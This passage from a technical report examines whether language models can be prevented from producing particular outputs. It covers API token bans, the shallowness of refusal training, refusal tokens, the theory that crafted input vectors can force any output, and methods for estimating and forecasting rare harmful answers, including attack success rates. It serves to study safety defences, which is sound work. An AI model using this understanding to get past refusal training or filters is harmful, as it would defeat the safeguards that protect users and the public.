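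*GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask switched on, rewarding it for the quality of complete outputs. The mask still provides the guarantee, and training is meant to reduce how much the mask lowers output quality.

### What current interfaces allow

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all these methods. Customers of closed models can use only those the company's interface offers, and most current interfaces no longer offer token biases.

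OpenAI still documents the setting for supported models, but says only that a bias of −100 "strongly discourages" a token. The word may still appear with different capital letters or as a sequence of other tokens. In an earlier version, OpenAI said that −100 would "in most cases" block the token. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, goes further and says that −100 "should result in a ban". It also says that the reasoning models in its service do not support token biases.

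In July 2026, Schmalbach tried the setting on nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the GPT-5.6 family, and every one returned an error. The tests did not cover the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's newer Responses interface and Anthropic's interface for Claude do not have the setting. Where it is missing, customers also cannot use the method that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for testing a closed model for never-first tokens.

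OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, listed 115 models as supporting token biases, but the list was not fully reliable. One provider of a Qwen model advertised the setting but rejected every request that used it, and a provider of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS accepted a bias of −100 and ignored it. A customer who relies on a ban therefore has to test it with the exact model and provider, for instance by banning a word that the model would otherwise almost certainly write.

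## Refused outputs and the kinds of guarantee

Developers of current chat models rely heavily on refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The evidence suggests that a refused answer is missing because the network gives it a low probability after that particular prompt, not because the output layer excludes it.

### Refusal depends on the prompt

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses to explain how to break into someone's house. An answer would need words like "door", "lock" and "window", which the model also needs for advice on home repairs. If refusal training had made these words' tokens impossible to rank first, greedy decoding could not have produced them in harmless answers either.

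If greedy decoding emits a token once, even in a harmless answer, without a tie or any adjustment to the logits, then the token ranks first in some region of hidden states, and at least one prompt leads there.

The prompt changes the hidden state but not the unembedding matrix, so when a model answers one request and refuses a similar one, the difference must come from the hidden states.

Under plain sampling, a refused text is always possible, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all above zero. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to only one text, and perhaps no prompt leads to a given harmful one. But that would be a property of the whole network, so nobody could determine it from the unembedding matrix alone.

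Finding out how rare refused answers are takes measurement. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. They generated one answer per request with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 at a temperature of 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
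|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful answer. The greedy column is much less sensitive, and it shows harmful answers from all five models, though Olmo-3-7B's figure comes from a single request. For 82% of requests, all 10,000 of Olmo-3-7B's answers were harmless, but this doesn't prove that harmful answers were excluded, since the same result is compatible with a harmful rate of up to about three in 10,000.

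### Where refusal training changes the output

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, the versions that had not yet had any chat or refusal training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers written by another model. At each position in those answers, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the KL divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

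Here pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base model's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. D was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The comparison doesn't isolate training on refusals, so some of this difference may come from general chat training.

The chat models' refusals also nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's chat model opened with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

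These openings greatly reduce harmful answers, even in base models. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can achieve most of its effect by making the opening likely.

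This is enough in ordinary use because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 50% to one in a million and leaves the later tokens' probabilities unchanged. The whole answer becomes 500,000 times less likely, even if it is 300 tokens long.

The change is concentrated at the start of the answer, which is further evidence that geometry does not exclude the harmful words. Training can change the unembedding matrix, but the model uses the same matrix at every position. If training had moved the rows for harmful words inside the hull, those words could not rank first anywhere in the answer. A change that is large at the first few positions and small later must come mainly from the hidden states.

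Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example answers hardly ever start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it has written itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely reaches the later parts of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to correct them.

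### Making the suppression deeper

To extend the effect, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came at the start. Otherwise, it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, to train the model to stop partway through. They also included harmless instructions to keep the model useful.

The divergence from the base model rose at later positions. Success rates for three types of attack fell from 36.5–84.3% to 1.0–19.0%. In a test of general usefulness, the share of answers that beat a reference model's fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

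*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a staged training method, which it compares with standard direct preference optimisation (training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). On the paper's measure, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 of harmful answers rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. Total suppression over the first 128 positions roughly tripled.

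Models also carry information about harm far into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the marker tokens that normally open a model's reply. A simple linear test on the internal vectors at those markers separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better as the answer got longer. The vectors at ordinary text tokens gave a much weaker signal. This fits the view that refusal depends on what the network computes from the context, which a test of the output layer alone cannot detect.

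### A token that stands for refusal

A developer can also tie refusal to one token. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added two tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B. During training, they put one at the start of every refusal and the other at the start of every ordinary answer, so the model learned to begin each reply with one of them.

The software emits the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold T. The developer can make the model refuse more or less often by changing T, without retraining. With T at 10%, the model refused 100% of unsafe requests, up from 99.5% under normal sampling. But it also refused 22.8% of harmless requests that resembled ones it should refuse, up from 13.3%.

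For such a model, the hull test matters for safety because greedy decoding would never emit the refusal token if its row were inside the hull. The threshold rule could still emit it, since a token that can never rank first, such as D in the four-token example, can still reach a probability of 26%.

Even full control over the token would not give full control over the reply. Jain and colleagues had another model judge whether each reply was really a refusal:

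| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 |
| Answer token | 46 | 277 |

Many of the 29 mismatches came from questions that treated the model as a person. When asked for its opinion on climate change, for example, the model replied that it had none and then summarised the scientific consensus, which Jain and colleagues consider appropriate. Of the replies that followed the answer token, 14% were still refusals, written in ordinary words. A proof about the refusal token therefore covers that token and any software that responds to it, but not the text that follows.

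### What surjectivity implies for safety training

Jiang and Haghtalab draw a much broader conclusion from their theorem that some input embeddings can produce any output vector. They write that, at least in theory, safety training on several common architectures cannot prevent harmful output. For language models, this depends on four premises:

| Premise | What it supports | What happens without it |
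|---|---|---|
| Someone can feed the model any input vectors | Some input produces any chosen output of the last block | The theorem does not apply to text prompts |
| A direction separates each required token's row from the others | Some output vector ranks the token first | A never-first token still can't rank first |
| The search for an input is unlimited | Someone can find the input | The input exists, but finding it may be impractical |
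| A known text defines the harm | There is a definite target to search for | The theorem doesn't identify harmful information that the searcher lacks |

Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge most of these limits, but they doubt that the difficulty of the search offers much protection. An attacker needs to succeed only sometimes, and so many attacks have succeeded that computing power is probably rarely the obstacle. But those attacks are direct evidence that refusal training is fallible, with or without the theorem.

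The fourth premise limits the conclusion most. Someone who must specify a harmful text in full already has it, and Jiang and Haghtalab agree that such a person can't extract new information. They leave open how much of an output someone must know in advance. They consider the risk greater for robots, because a movement can do harm even when it is known in advance. For one common design of robot controller, they prove that almost every sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that produces it.

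The theorem also holds for nearly any weights, including those of an untrained network, so we can't use it to determine whether safety training has made a harmful output a million times rarer. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against reading too much into outputs from unusual inputs, since GPT-2 could produce a sentence from a news article published years after its training. By the same reasoning, a harmful text produced from such an input is not evidence that the model had learned its contents.

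The theorem matters mainly for greedy decoding, since plain sampling can already produce any text. Jiang and Haghtalab do not claim the converse, because a model that can't produce some outputs may still produce every harmful one.

Because of the gap between vectors and text, Mishra and colleagues urge evaluators to separate tests that alter a model's internal vectors from tests that use only prompts. Success in the first kind of test establishes neither that a prompt could do the same nor that prompts are safe.

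Jiang and Haghtalab's practical conclusion, that training alone is not a sufficient defence, is narrower and better supported. They contrast "train-for-safety", which builds restrictions into the weights, with "filter-for-safety", which checks what the model has generated. Training keeps generation fast, while filtering wastes the time spent generating the answers it discards.

Filters differ in what they can guarantee. A rule that blocks an exact string can do so for every input, but it misses rewordings. A learned classifier can detect harm in many wordings, but it makes mistakes, so its developers have to test it much as they test the model.

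### Four kinds of guarantee

Claims that a model "cannot" produce something can mean very different things:

| Guarantee | What it means | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| For every hidden state | The token can't rank first, whatever vector reaches the output layer | The hull test |
| For every input | No permitted input makes the system produce the output | An output mask, a grammar, or a proof about the whole network |
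| With an estimated probability | Inputs of a stated kind produce the output at roughly a stated rate | Sampling or a statistical estimate |
| On the cases tested | The output did not appear in a particular set of tests | Running the tests |

Under greedy decoding with unadjusted logits, a token that can't rank first for any hidden state can't appear for any input. Its probability is therefore zero for every distribution of inputs, so it never appears in a test. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, prompts in the earlier toy model could produce only 360 hidden states, and none of them put M first, although other hidden states could.

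Refusal training alone provides only the last two guarantees. Developers usually have test results, and statistical methods can use some of these to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

### Estimating how often a token ranks first

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the rare event at the centre of this report: a given token ranking first. For inputs x drawn from a distribution 𝒟, they estimate

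P(the logit of token t is higher than every other logit).

This is the chance that a random input produces a hidden state in the token's winning region.

The researchers used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They tested eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words, and drew each token in an input independently. To find the true rate at which each model output each token, they ran it on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always fail to produce the target token even once.

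Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which means they draw inputs from a new distribution q that favours inputs likely to produce the target token, then correct for the change. Each input for which the model ranks the target first counts as p(x)/q(x) of a hit, where p is the original distribution. If an input has a probability of one in a million under p and one in 100 under q, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. One method chooses each input token separately, according to how much it tends to raise the target's logit. The other changes one input token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

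The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs and don't need to find one that puts the target first:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each observed hidden state into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 hidden states, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share that falls in the token's winning region.
- Gaussian Logit Difference records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and fits a bell curve to the gap. The curve's tail gives the chance that the gap closes.

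Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, choosing input tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the output. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if we treat the hash as random. Developers could also use a good estimate in training, by adjusting the model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output.

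They acknowledge that the single-token setting is unrealistic, since a developer worried about one token could simply filter it out. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and real prompts aren't sequences of independent random tokens.

### When an estimate of zero is wrong

Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. These estimates were wrong, because every target token had ranked first at least once in the 4.3 billion runs. An estimate of zero means only that the sampling found no example, while a hull test without a bias can prove that no hidden state puts the token first.

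Estimates of zero also make the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. The score is infinite when q is zero, 6.7 when q is ten times too low, and 1.4 when q is ten times too high. To avoid infinite scores, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those rates in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

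Parulekar and Liu also propose a new estimator, which approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to those the model computes just before its final normalisation. At each stage, it keeps the vectors that bring the target token closest to first place, copies them and varies the copies at random. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If each stage keeps one vector in ten, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million.

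On Wu and Hilton's models, when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a danger may therefore prefer the decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

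The new method searches among vectors instead of prompts, so it can count vectors that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu say it is "not a formal safety-certification method", and they have not tested it on models with more than four layers.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers to estimate the probability of a harmful one. For a given request, they drew answers from a modified copy of the model that gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

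### Forecasting from small tests

A company can test thousands of requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk across many more requests from the riskiest ones in a small test. They call a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, suggests that −ln Q(n) falls by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 100,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 8.0, so the forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000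 is about one in 3,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

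Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the real risk may be higher. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller test on sampled answers, which counted any answer containing a telltale keyword.

Low risks can add up over many requests. If each of 200,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

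The forecasts depend on future requests resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the requests differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.
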